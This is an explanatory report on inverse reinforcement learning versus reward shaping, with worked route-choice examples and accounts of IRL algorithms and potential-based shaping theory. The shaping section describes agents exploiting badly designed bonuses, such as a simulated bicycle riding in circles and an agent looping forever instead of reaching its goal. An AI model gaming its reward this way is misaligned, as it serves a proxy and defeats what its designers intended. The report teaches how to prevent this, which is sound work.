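# Inverse reinforcement learning compared with reward shaping

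## What is the difference between learning a reward and adjusting one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that scores what it did, and changes its behaviour so that later rewards are higher. Programs have reached superhuman play at chess this way, and developers now use it to train robots and language models. If the reward leaves out safety, nothing in the training pushes the system towards it.

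Somebody therefore has to supply the reward. One option is to learn it through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which uses recordings of an expert at work to infer a score that rates the expert's behaviour as good. The other is reward shaping, in which a person writes a reward by hand and adjusts it while the system trains. The two methods differ in where the numbers in the reward come from, but they are easy to confuse because both can end in the same formula with the same numbers.

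### The basic terms

The state of a robot that carries parcels across a city is its situation at one moment, including its position, its battery charge and the traffic ahead. An action is something it can do from that state, such as turning left or waiting. The policy is the rule that picks the action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a mapping from states to actions, which can be as simple as a lookup table or as elaborate as a procedure that searches ahead. In large modern systems it is usually a neural network. A policy can also involve chance, so that the robot turns left seven times in ten from the same state.

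The reward function gives the robot a number at each step, say +10 for handing over the parcel and -1 for every minute on the road. The return adds these numbers up over an episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task, and counts later rewards for less. A discount factor, gamma, sets how much less:

return = r0 + gamma × r1 + gamma² × r2 + …

With gamma at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return, and one that arrives ten steps from now adds about 3.5. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) formally states the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected return, which can mean passing up the largest immediate reward. A two-minute detour, for example, may lead to an empty road. In chess, the only reward comes at the end, so the learner has to work out which of forty moves contributed to it.

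The same terms apply somewhat loosely to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the model often receives a single reward for the finished response.

The reward in chess is easy to specify because the rules supply it: 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most tasks don't come with a reward. Rawat and Rust repeat two examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. People can easily recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it is much harder to write a function that scores every movement of the spatula.

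Developers can also work from demonstrations and verifiers. A demonstration is a recorded example of an expert doing the task, such as the log of a courier's delivery trip or an expert's written answer to a prompt. It shows good behaviour but carries no score. A verifier is a program that checks whether an output is correct. It can score attempts without showing how to make a good one. Examples include a set of unit tests for code and, for arithmetic, a program that compares the model's final answer with the known one.

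A verifier rarely covers everything developers care about, so they often build a reward by adding up several fixed, measurable components, each multiplied by its own number, called a weight. *ReasonXL* (2026), a project on getting language models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish and French, uses such a reward. One component is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Another, with a weight of 0.2, uses a language-identification program to score whether the model stayed in the target language. A third, with a weight of 0.1, scores the formatting.

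### What goes in and what comes out

A developer who uses IRL starts with demonstrations but no reward function. The developer also needs a real or simulated environment for the policy to act in, and has to decide which properties of behaviour the reward may depend on. Training then usually alternates between updating the reward so that the demonstrations score better than the policy's own behaviour, and updating the policy so that it scores better under the new reward. This produces both a reward function and a policy trained on it.

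Route planning shows why it can be useful to infer a reward from behaviour. Each trip a person takes reflects an unstated trade-off among traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) used past trips to infer a reward for each road segment, and reported gains in route accuracy of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. The researchers could have trained a policy to copy the trips directly, but that policy would have to run at every step of every request. The rewards for road segments need computing only once, and ordinary route-search software can then use them to find the best path between any two points.

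The same argument comes up with language models. Developers already use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce expert answers word by word. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) point out in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* that fine-tuning leaves the developer with no explicit objective to inspect or optimise further. They used IRL to learn one, fitting a reward to expert answers using a few named properties such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length.

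In reward shaping, a developer starts with a reward that people have already written and adds either an extra guidance term or a set of starting weights. At each step the policy trains on the current reward, and in many methods the guidance or the weights also change during training. The output is a policy, and the reward still has the components the developer started with, perhaps in different proportions.

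Guidance terms help when the task reward is too sparse to learn from. In one experiment in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), an agent had to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. The task reward was -1 if the pole fell and 0 the rest of the time, which gave an untrained agent very little feedback. The researchers added 0.1 whenever the push on the cart had the same sign as the pole's lean, so the agent got a hint about good technique many times per attempt.

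Changing the weights addresses a different problem, which is that reward components improve at different speeds. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics with three components: accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Their starting weights included 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, respectively, and a roughly equal split. They found that some components reach their ceiling early, after which keeping a fixed weight on them mostly wastes effort, so they let the weights change during training. *JudgePanel* (2026) applies a simpler rule to four components, raising a component's weight when it is far from a target score and lowering it when it is close.

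### Two senses of "reward shaping"

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "reward shaping", which matters because guarantees that hold under the narrow definition do not necessarily hold under the broad one.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the older, strict sense of reward shaping as adding an auxiliary term F to the task reward R, training the policy on R + F, and still judging the policy by R alone. The pole-balancing experiment fits this sense because the policy is judged by whether the pole stayed up, however many bonuses of 0.1 the cart collects. The best-known theoretical result in the area is also about shaping in this sense, and concerns a restricted form of F called potential-based shaping.

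Bahrpeyma separates this from reward replacement, where a learned or generated reward takes the place of R during training. IRL in its usual form counts as replacement, since the policy trains on the inferred reward and there is often no separate task reward. Bahrpeyma proposed these exact boundaries to organise the literature, and other researchers might draw them differently. Still, it is useful to ask of any method whether the original task reward is still there and whether it still decides what counts as success.

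Work on language models often uses "reward shaping" more loosely. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), named after a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, includes a table of "reward shaping components". For grade-school mathematics problems, the table gives 2.0 for a correct answer, 0.5 for the expected format and 0.1 for a non-empty reasoning section. For programming problems, it gives 1.0 for code that passes all the tests. In the strict sense, the reward for a correct answer would be the task reward and only the rest would be shaping, but the table lists them all as shaping components. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) stays closer to the older usage, reserving the phrase for auxiliary terms used alongside the main verifier. It warns that weighting one of these terms too heavily can displace the main objective.

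Some methods are hard to classify. Hu and colleagues later multiplied the guidance term by a learned weight z, so that the policy trains on r + z × f, where r is the task reward and f the guidance. The weight applies only to the guidance, and the researchers tune it so that the resulting policy earns more of r. Because r remains the fixed measure of success, Bahrpeyma counts the method as shaping proper, even though changing a weight resembles shaping in the loose sense. Lu and colleagues let the weights on all three components change, including the one on accuracy. This leaves no single total as a fixed measure, so they compare training runs on all three components side by side.

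In the rest of this report, "reward shaping" covers both additive shaping, which adds a guidance term to a task reward, and reweighting, which changes the weights on fixed reward components while the policy trains. The narrower terms appear where the difference affects the argument.

### Three routes for a delivery robot

A small example makes the contrast concrete. Suppose the delivery robot can choose among three routes, and each route has a speed score and a safety score out of ten. The reward for a route is

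reward = w × speed + (1 - w) × safety

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The robot makes one choice per delivery, so the return is just the reward and discounting plays no part.

| Route | Speed | Safety | Reward at w = 0.4 | Reward at w = 0.5 | Reward at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Middle | 7 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Slow | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

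At w = 0.5, the Middle route wins with 6.5 against 6 for each of the others. A fairly small change in w changes the winner. Slow is best when w is below 3/7 (about 0.43), Fast is best above 4/7 (about 0.57), and Middle is best in between.

With IRL, the developer infers w by watching a human driver make the same deliveries and finding which values of w would make the driver's choices best. If the driver keeps taking Middle, w must lie between 3/7 and 4/7, and if the driver keeps taking Fast, w must be at least 4/7. In both cases the trips only narrow w to a range, so the IRL method needs another rule to pick a value within it. The robot then trains on the resulting reward.

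With reweighting, the developer picks a starting value for w, say 0.5, and the robot learns to take Middle. If the robot's speed then lags behind a target, the developer's rule shifts weight towards speed. Once w reaches 0.6, the robot switches to Fast, which scores 6.8 against Middle's 6.6. The rule changes w based on the robot's own progress towards the developer's target, without using any evidence from a driver.

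With additive shaping, the developer would keep w at 0.5 and might add a training bonus of 1 for the Slow route, perhaps to make the robot cautious at first. Slow then scores 7 during training, the highest score of any route. But it is still worth only 6 under the task reward, half a point less than Middle, so this particular bonus has taught the robot the wrong route.

Real systems have more features but can have much the same structure. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, wanted two powered wheelchair-like vehicles to travel side by side so that their passengers could talk. They recorded ten pairs of people driving the vehicles around an office for a total of 409 minutes. At each sampled moment, their software generated a set of possible paths and marked the one closest to what the driver did. IRL then found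 the non-negative weights, on features such as speed, acceleration and distance between the vehicles, that made the marked paths most probable. The researchers chose the features and took the preferred values, such as a separation of about 1.4 metres, from the recordings. IRL supplied only the weights, much as it supplies only w in the three-route example.

In simulation, the resulting planner kept the vehicles in a formation suited to conversation 81.2% of the time in a clear aisle going anticlockwise, and 91.5% going clockwise. The human drivers it had learned from managed 52.9% and 56.0%.

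## How does inverse reinforcement learning turn demonstrations into a reward?

IRL algorithms differ mainly in how they choose among the many rewards that fit the same demonstrations, such as the range of weights that fits a driver who always takes Middle. They also differ in what the reward can depend on, from a short list of features to whatever features a neural network learns.

### Rewards that make the expert optimal

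Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the simplest case, in which the developer knows the expert's entire policy and looks for every reward that would make it optimal. The reward R(s) depends only on the state. The value of taking action a in state s is then

R(s) + gamma × (average value of the next state after a)

As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, R(s) is the same whichever action the expert takes, so it drops out when comparing actions. What remains is a condition on where the actions lead. For every state s and every alternative action a,

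Σ P(s' | s, expert's action) × V(s') ≥ Σ P(s' | s, a) × V(s')

P is the probability of moving to state s', V(s') is the expert's expected return from that state, and the sums run over all possible next states. V is a weighted sum of rewards, because the expert's policy determines how often the expert visits each state. The condition is therefore a set of linear inequalities in R, which standard software can solve.

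Too many rewards make the expert's policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, since every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by the widest margin, summed over all states. Doubling every reward would double the margin, so they capped the size of the reward. They also subtracted a penalty for large rewards, which favours simple solutions with zeros in most states.

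In the three-route example, Middle beats Fast by 4 - 7w and Slow by 7w - 3. The smaller of these leads is largest at w = 0.5, where both equal 0.5, so the margin rule gives w = 0.5. If the driver always takes Fast, the rule gives w = 1, and the reward gives safety no weight. The trips don't show that the driver cares nothing for safety, because w = 0.6 fits them just as well, and the margin rule is only a convention for choosing among rewards that fit.

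Ng and Russell gave two more algorithms, one for state spaces too large to list and one for cases where the developer has only sample trajectories. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) describe the original proposal as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

### Matching the expert's features

A robot can do as well as the expert without learning the expert's reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off factors such as speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane. They knew how to drive but weren't confident they could specify how much weight each factor should get. In practice, they wrote, engineers tweak such a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, and they gave reward shaping as an example.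 With their method, someone still has to choose the features by hand, but not the weights.

It relies on a quantity called the feature expectation. To compute it, add up each feature over an episode, discounting later steps just as the return does, and average over many episodes. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, then the expected return is the same weighted sum of the feature expectations:

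expected return = w1 × μ1 + w2 × μ2 + …

Now suppose the robot's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and that the true weights, whatever they are, have length at most 1 (the length is the square root of the sum of their squares). Then

|expert's return - robot's return| = |w · (μ_expert - μ_robot)| ≤ (length of w) × (distance) ≤ ε

This holds for every such w, including the one the expert uses. For example, if the human driver averages 7 for speed and 6 for safety, and the robot averages 6.9 and 5.9, the distance between them is about 0.14. The robot can therefore fall short by at most that much, however the driver weighs speed against safety.

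The argument depends on the reward being linear in the listed features. If the driver also cares about something unlisted, such as noise, the robot can match both averages and still do worse than the driver. Abbeel and Ng showed that this extra loss is at most proportional to the largest gap, at any state, between the true reward and its best linear approximation from the features.

To find a matching policy, their algorithm keeps a list of every policy it has tried. In each round it picks the weights that put the expert furthest ahead of the closest rival on the list. It then trains a new policy on those weights and adds it to the list, stopping once the expert's lead falls below ε. Starting from Fast, the three-route example takes three rounds:

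| Round | Policies on the list | Weights (speed, safety) | Expert's lead | Best route under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | (-0.6, 0.8) | 5 | Slow |
| 2 | Fast, Slow | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | Middle |
| 3 | Fast, Slow, Middle | any | 0 | (stop) |

The round 1 weights penalise speed, which no courier company would want. They are useful only because they steer the search away from Fast. The algorithm also needs to keep its old policies for comparison. If round 2 had compared the expert with Slow alone, the algorithm would have chosen weights of (0.8, -0.6), the robot would have gone back to Fast, and the two routes would have alternated forever.

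Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm always stops, and worked out how many demonstrations are enough. Their formula gives a worst-case guarantee with 95% confidence from about 1,750 demonstrations when there are two features, gamma is 0.9, and the tolerance is 1 on a return that can't exceed 10. They also stated that the algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the true reward, since the guarantee depends only on matching the features.

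### Maximum entropy IRL

Matching features still leaves a choice to make. Real drivers are inconsistent, and their behaviour is often not the best under any single reward. In that case only a mixture of policies can match their averages, and usually many different mixtures can. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose between them by taking the most spread-out distribution over paths that still matches the expert's features, so that the model has no preferences beyond those the features call for. This distribution has a simple form:

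P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

f(path) is the list of feature totals along the path, θ is the list of weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.72.

The algorithm looks for the θ that makes the demonstrated paths most probable, by repeatedly nudging the weights in the direction that raises that probability fastest. This direction is called the gradient, and it turns out to be

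gradient = (expert's average features) - (policy's average features)

If the expert's paths are safer on average than the policy's, the weight on safety goes up. When the averages match, the weights stop changing, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

In the three-route example, suppose the weights on speed and safety both start at 0.5 (they no longer have to add up to 1) and the expert always takes Middle. The rewards are 6 for Fast, 6.5 for Middle and 6 for Slow. Exponentiating these gives about 403, 665 and 403, and dividing by the total gives route probabilities of about 0.274, 0.452 and 0.274. A policy that picks routes with these probabilities averages 6.726 for speed and 5.726 for safety. The expert averages 7 and 6, so the gradient, which is the difference between the two, is about (0.274, 0.274).

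Adding the whole gradient to the weights brings both to about 0.774. The trade-off between speed and safety is unchanged, because the two weights are still equal. But the scale of the reward has grown, which widens Middle's lead over the other routes from 0.5 to 0.774. The policy now takes Middle 52% of the time instead of 45%, and each of the others 24%.

If the expert instead always takes Fast, the gradient at the same starting point is about (3.27, -3.73). A step of one tenth of that gradient moves the weights to about (0.83, 0.13) and raises the probability of Fast from 27% to 87%.

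If the expert always takes Middle, the weights keep growing, ever more slowly, because no finite weights give Middle a probability of exactly 1. The developer can prevent this by stopping early or penalising large weights. If the expert takes Middle eight times in ten and each of the other routes once, both weights settle at about 2.08, and the policy reproduces those proportions exactly. The method can therefore handle occasional odd choices by the expert, which cause trouble for a method that looks for a reward under which every demonstration is optimal.

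Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, too many to list every path. Instead, the method calculates the probability of each turn in one pass backwards from the destination, then the expected number of visits to each segment in a pass forwards from the start. These expected visits are enough to calculate the gradient. The model used 22 features, which counted road types, speeds, lanes and turns. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier IRL method based on margins.

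### A classifier in place of the weights

All of these methods require someone to choose the features. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) shows that when the reward can be any function of the state and action, running IRL and then training a policy on the result gives a policy that visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the expert does. The policy is guaranteed only to match the expert on the chosen features if the reward is limited to a weighted sum of them.

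Exact matching isn't practical, because a finite set of demonstrations covers only a tiny part of a large environment. A policy that matched the demonstrations exactly could never do anything they leave out. Ho and Ermon therefore used a softer measure of difference, which a classifier can estimate. This idea was already implicit in Abbeel and Ng's earlier algorithm. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes that algorithm's weights in each round as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy so far.

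Their method, GAIL, trains a neural network called the discriminator on pairs of states and actions, some from the demonstrations and some from the policy. Its output D(s, a) is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the pair is to have come from the policy. The two networks push the following quantity in opposite directions:

E_policy[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 - D(s, a))] - λ × H(policy)

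E means an average over samples, H(policy) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets how much that randomness counts. Training the discriminator raises the total, and training the policy lowers it. In practice, the policy trains on a reward of -log D(s, a), which is high for actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. Behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy the expert's actions, never got above 60% of the expert's performance. On a four-legged robot called Ant, two methods with linear rewards did worse than picking actions at random, which shows that feature matching can fail badly when the features are wrong. On a task called Reacher, however, behavioural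 cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

### The loop as a two-player game

Most IRL methods now follow the same loop:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Update the reward so that the demonstrations score better relative to the recorded samples. With linear features, this means adding a fraction of the gap in average features to the weights. In GAIL, it means a training step on the discriminator.
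3. Update the policy so that it scores better on the new reward.
4. Repeat until the policy's behaviour is close enough to the demonstrations.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a zero-sum game between two players:

min over policies, max over rewards: J(expert, reward) - J(policy, reward)

In this two-player game, one player picks the reward under which the expert's expected return, J, exceeds the policy's by the most, and the other picks a policy to close that gap. If the second player can reduce the gap to zero for every reward the first can choose, the policy does at least as well as the expert under all of them. That includes the true reward as long as it is in the set, even if nobody knows which one it is.

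When each player responds only to the other's latest move, they can keep alternating, as in the example with Fast and Slow. Algorithms avoid this by remembering earlier moves or by moving in small steps. Ziebart and colleagues change the weights slightly and recompute the whole policy each time, while GAIL takes a small step for each player.

As the policy approaches the expert, the discriminator has less to go on. For any given action, the best possible discriminator outputs

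D = (how often the policy does it) / (how often the policy does it + how often the expert does it)

The expert chooses Middle 80% of the time and each other route 10% of the time. The starting policy takes Middle only 45% of the time, so the reward -log D strongly favours Middle, at about 1.02 compared with 0.31 for Fast. Once the policy takes Middle 76% of the time and the others 12% each, the rewards for Middle and Fast are about 0.72 and 0.61. When the proportions match exactly, D is 0.5 for every route, which the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes for GAIL in general. Every route then earns 0.69, so the reward no longer favours any of them.

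This is fine for imitation, because the policy has nothing left to learn from these demonstrations, but a perfectly matched discriminator is useless for training a second policy from scratch. In maximum entropy IRL with linear features, only the updates shrink toward zero. The weights in the same example settle at 2.08 each and still rank Middle above the others for any new policy. Later variants of GAIL, such as adversarial IRL (AIRL), split the discriminator into parts to try to extract a reward that lasts.

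### What the loop costs

Step 3 takes most of the computation. Training a policy on a known reward is already a hard problem, and an IRL method that fully solves it after every reward update does so dozens or hundreds of times. This is manageable for taxi routes because the map is known and the two passes over it are quick. It is much harder for a robot that has to learn by trial and error without a known map.

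Swamy and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a standard IRL algorithm needs a number of interactions proportional to A^T to get even halfway to good performance, where A is the number of actions and T is the length of an episode. With two actions and 50 steps, A^T is about 10^15. The difficulty is exploration, because if only one precise sequence of actions leads anywhere useful, a learner without guidance has to find it by chance. GAIL takes one policy step per reward update, which avoids solving the whole problem each time. Even so, Ho and Ermon reported that it needed about as much interaction as training the original experts had taken with the true reward.

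Swamy and colleagues' remedy uses the demonstrations to identify which states a good policy passes through. The learner starts many of its attempts from states that the expert reached, instead of always starting at the beginning, much like someone practising a maze from points along the correct path.

One version of the method trains a policy for each step, working backwards. It trains the last-step policy starting from the states the expert was in at that point, then trains one for the second-to-last step with the last-step policy already in place, and continues back to the start. A second version trains a single policy, starting from the expert's states at random times. In both, the number of interactions per round grows with the cube of the episode length rather than exponentially.

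The drawback of this saving is that a learner that always starts from the expert's states gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In an episode of T steps, its worst-case loss grows with T² times the average training error, compared with T times the error for standard IRL. With 100 steps and an average error of 0.001 in both cases, those limits are 10 and 0.1.

To balance the two, Swamy and colleagues developed FILTER, which mixes expert starts with ordinary ones. Given 25 demonstrations per task, FILTER found strong policies much faster than a well-tuned version of GAIL in four of five simulated environments. An even mix worked best for walking and running tasks, but starting every attempt from an expert state worked better in mazes, where exploration is the main difficulty.

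The approach requires being able to start the learner in any chosen state. Most simulators allow this, but a real robot can't start an attempt halfway through a fall. Language models make this easy, since a developer can start the model from the first half of an expert's answer.

### Is supervised fine-tuning already a form of IRL?

Developers who have expert answers to prompts usually skip the loop and use supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, SFT is equivalent to an IRL method called IQ-Learn.

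IQ-Learn replaces the separate reward and policy with a single function Q(s, a), which scores an action by its reward plus the value of everything that follows. Both can be recovered from Q. The value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over actions, and the policy is given by log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) - V(s). The reward for a step is Q(s, a) - V(s'), where s' is the next state. The method looks for the Q that maximises the total reward along the expert's path minus the value of the starting state:

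[Q(s0, a0) - V(s1)] + [Q(s1, a1) - V(s2)] + … - V(s0)

Regrouping the terms pairs each Q with the V of its own state, so the sum becomes [Q(s0, a0) - V(s0)] + [Q(s1, a1) - V(s1)] + …. This is the log-probability of the expert's tokens (words or word fragments) under the policy, the quantity that SFT maximises.

The regrouping works only if each action leads to exactly one next state, there is no discounting (gamma is 1), the value after the final token is zero, and the IRL objective has no penalty on the reward beyond a linear term. Text meets the first condition because writing a token adds it to the end. A robot on a slippery floor violates it because the same action can lead to different states, so the result doesn't make behavioural cloning equivalent to IRL in general.

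Another way to reach a similar conclusion is through the language-model version of the maximum entropy formula, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) set out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*:

π(response) ∝ π0(response) × exp(reward(response) / β)

Here π0 is a reference model, and β sets how strongly the policy is kept close to it. If the reward can be any function, every policy has some reward that produces it. Finding the reward that makes the expert's answers most probable is then the same as finding the policy that does so, which is what SFT does. An explicit reward changes the result only if the developer restricts what the reward can depend on or uses it for something SFT doesn't do.

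Restricting the reward to a few named features, as Wiliński and colleagues did, forces the model of the expert to be simple and gives the developer weights to read. But it brings back the loop, because the gradient compares the expert's features with an average over all the responses the model could give. Nobody can list all those responses, so the developer has to sample from the model.

Li and colleagues explored what else a reward can do by extracting one from an ordinary fine-tuned model and training on it. Their reward for each token is

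log π_SFT(token) - log π_half(token)

where π_half is a copy of the model saved after half of the fine-tuning examples. A token scores well if the second half of the training made it more likely. The subtraction is there because log-probabilities are never positive, so a model rewarded with log π_SFT alone could raise its total by writing less.

In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that rate for five hours of overtime. The researchers changed a correct solution to multiply by 2.2 instead. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little at most of the other tokens. SFT does not provide such a score for an answer that no expert wrote.

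The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on this reward for four base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the same 100,000 prompts and expert answers they had used for fine-tuning. GPT-4o, the judge on the AlpacaEval benchmark, preferred the new models' answers to those of the fine-tuned models 57% to 67% of the time. Without the subtraction, the figure fell to between 45% and 51%.

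The second stage used no new demonstrations, so the improvement can't have come from extra information about what experts do. It most likely came from practice on the model's own responses. During SFT, the model always predicts the next token of an expert's text, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. A reward can score whatever the model writes, including what it writes after an error.

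An explicit reward can also remain useful when the policy it came with doesn't suit a new robot. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a policy that is optimal for the expert may not be optimal for a robot with a different body or abilities. A delivery robot that can't climb kerbs gains little from copying a cyclist's turns. But if the cyclist's trips yield usable weights on speed and safety, the robot can apply them to the routes it can take.

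## When does adding a shaping term leave the best policy unchanged?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because part of every lap headed towards the goal and earned the bonus again.

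University slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use the example of a row of states in which each move gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move to the right, toward the goal. Stepping right and then back left earns 2 - 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this enough times collects more reward than it could by going straight to the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move to the left fixes the problem, because stepping right and back then totals -2, as it did before the bonus.

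### Paying the bonus back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this kind of fix into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which usually reflects how promising the state looks. A move from s to s' then earns an extra

F(s, s') = gamma × Φ(s') - Φ(s)

on top of the task reward. The agent gains the potential of the new state when it arrives and gives it back when it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this term exactly when it is optimal without it, however badly the designer chose the potentials.

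To see why, add up the extra rewards along any path s0, s1, s2 and so on, discounting as the return does:

[gamma × Φ(s1) - Φ(s0)] + gamma × [gamma × Φ(s2) - Φ(s1)] + gamma² × [gamma × Φ(s3) - Φ(s2)] + …

The potential of s1 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times multiplied by gamma, so it cancels. The same happens to s2 and every later state. After T steps, all that remains is

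gamma^T × Φ(sT) - Φ(s0)

If gamma is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the left-hand term shrinks to zero as T grows. The total is then -Φ(s0), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is therefore also nearly optimal under the original.

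A loop with two states shows the difference this makes. Set gamma to 0.9. State A leads only to B, and from B the agent can either go back to A or move on to a goal that pays 1 and ends the episode. Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each move from A to B. An agent that starts at A and loops forever collects the bonus on every other step:

0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5 / 0.19 ≈ 2.63

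Going straight to the goal pays only 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.40, so the best policy is to loop and never finish.

With a potential of 0.5 at B and 0 elsewhere, moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward, and leaving B subtracts 0.5 whichever way the agent goes. One trip round the loop therefore adds 0.45 - 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. The route to the goal has a return of 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 - 0.5) = 0.9, the same as without shaping.

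| Policy, starting from A | Task reward alone | Bonus of 0.5 for A to B | Potential of 0.5 at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Loop forever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

### Terms of any other form

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping term without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. The same term can still leave the best policy unchanged in the environment the designer has.

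A smaller bonus of 0.2 for moving from A to B, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged, because looping forever is worth about 1.05 and going to the goal is worth 1.10. But if the reward at the goal were 0.5 instead of 1, going there would be worth only 0.65, and looping would be better. The designer therefore has to know the goal's reward to use the small bonus safely, whereas the potential works for any reward and any map.

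*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing, for each task, all the reward changes that leave its optimal policies unchanged. The freedom to add a potential-based term is another reason many rewards fit the same demonstrations in IRL.

### When the episode ends

The cancellation leaves the term gamma^T × Φ(sT), which doesn't vanish if the episode stops after a few steps. The standard remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. According to Bahrpeyma, Grześ showed in 2017 that nonzero terminal potentials can change the policy an agent ends up with.

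Suppose B also leads to a dead end, which ends the episode with no reward, and the designer has given the dead end a potential of 1.5. Moving there from B earns a shaped reward of 0.9 × 1.5 - 0.5 = 0.85, compared with 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 for moving to the goal. Because the episode ends at the dead end, no later step subtracts its potential.

The bonus that caused the endless loop is the same mistake. Potentials of about -2.63 at A, -2.37 at B and -2.63 at the goal reproduce this bonus exactly. The theorem doesn't apply to it for only one reason, which is that the goal's potential isn't zero.

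Training software often cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential has to be zero at the cut-off too.

### Learning speed

The theorem only covers which policies are optimal. It doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds one, or which policy the agent has when training ends, even though designers usually add shaping to speed up learning.

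The ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state. The best action then earns exactly 0 on average and every other action earns less, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward. But a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess. Ng and colleagues tested such a guess on a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and an attempted move worked 80% of the time. They estimated the number of steps to the goal as the distance divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. According to lecture notes from Brown University, a terrible potential can waste exploration and slow learning, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same.

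Many algorithms keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) and revise them after each step. Wiewiora (2011), in a note first published in 2003, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose estimates start higher by Φ(s). The potential therefore works like a set of initial guesses, which experience gradually corrects.

This also means the potential's usefulness depends on where the estimates start. Müller and Kudenko tested the ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid. With all estimates starting at 1 or at -1, the agent hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. Starting at 0, it learned quickly but performed unsteadily for a while, and starting at 0.01 fixed the unsteadiness.

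The starting estimates matter because the agent mostly picks the action with the highest current estimate. If estimates start at 1, even the best action's estimate drops after one try, so the agent tries all the others, often several times. If they start at -1, one try can raise a poor action's estimate above the rest, and the agent keeps repeating it. If they start at 0.01, the best action's estimate barely drops when the agent tries it, while the estimates of bad actions fall clearly below it.

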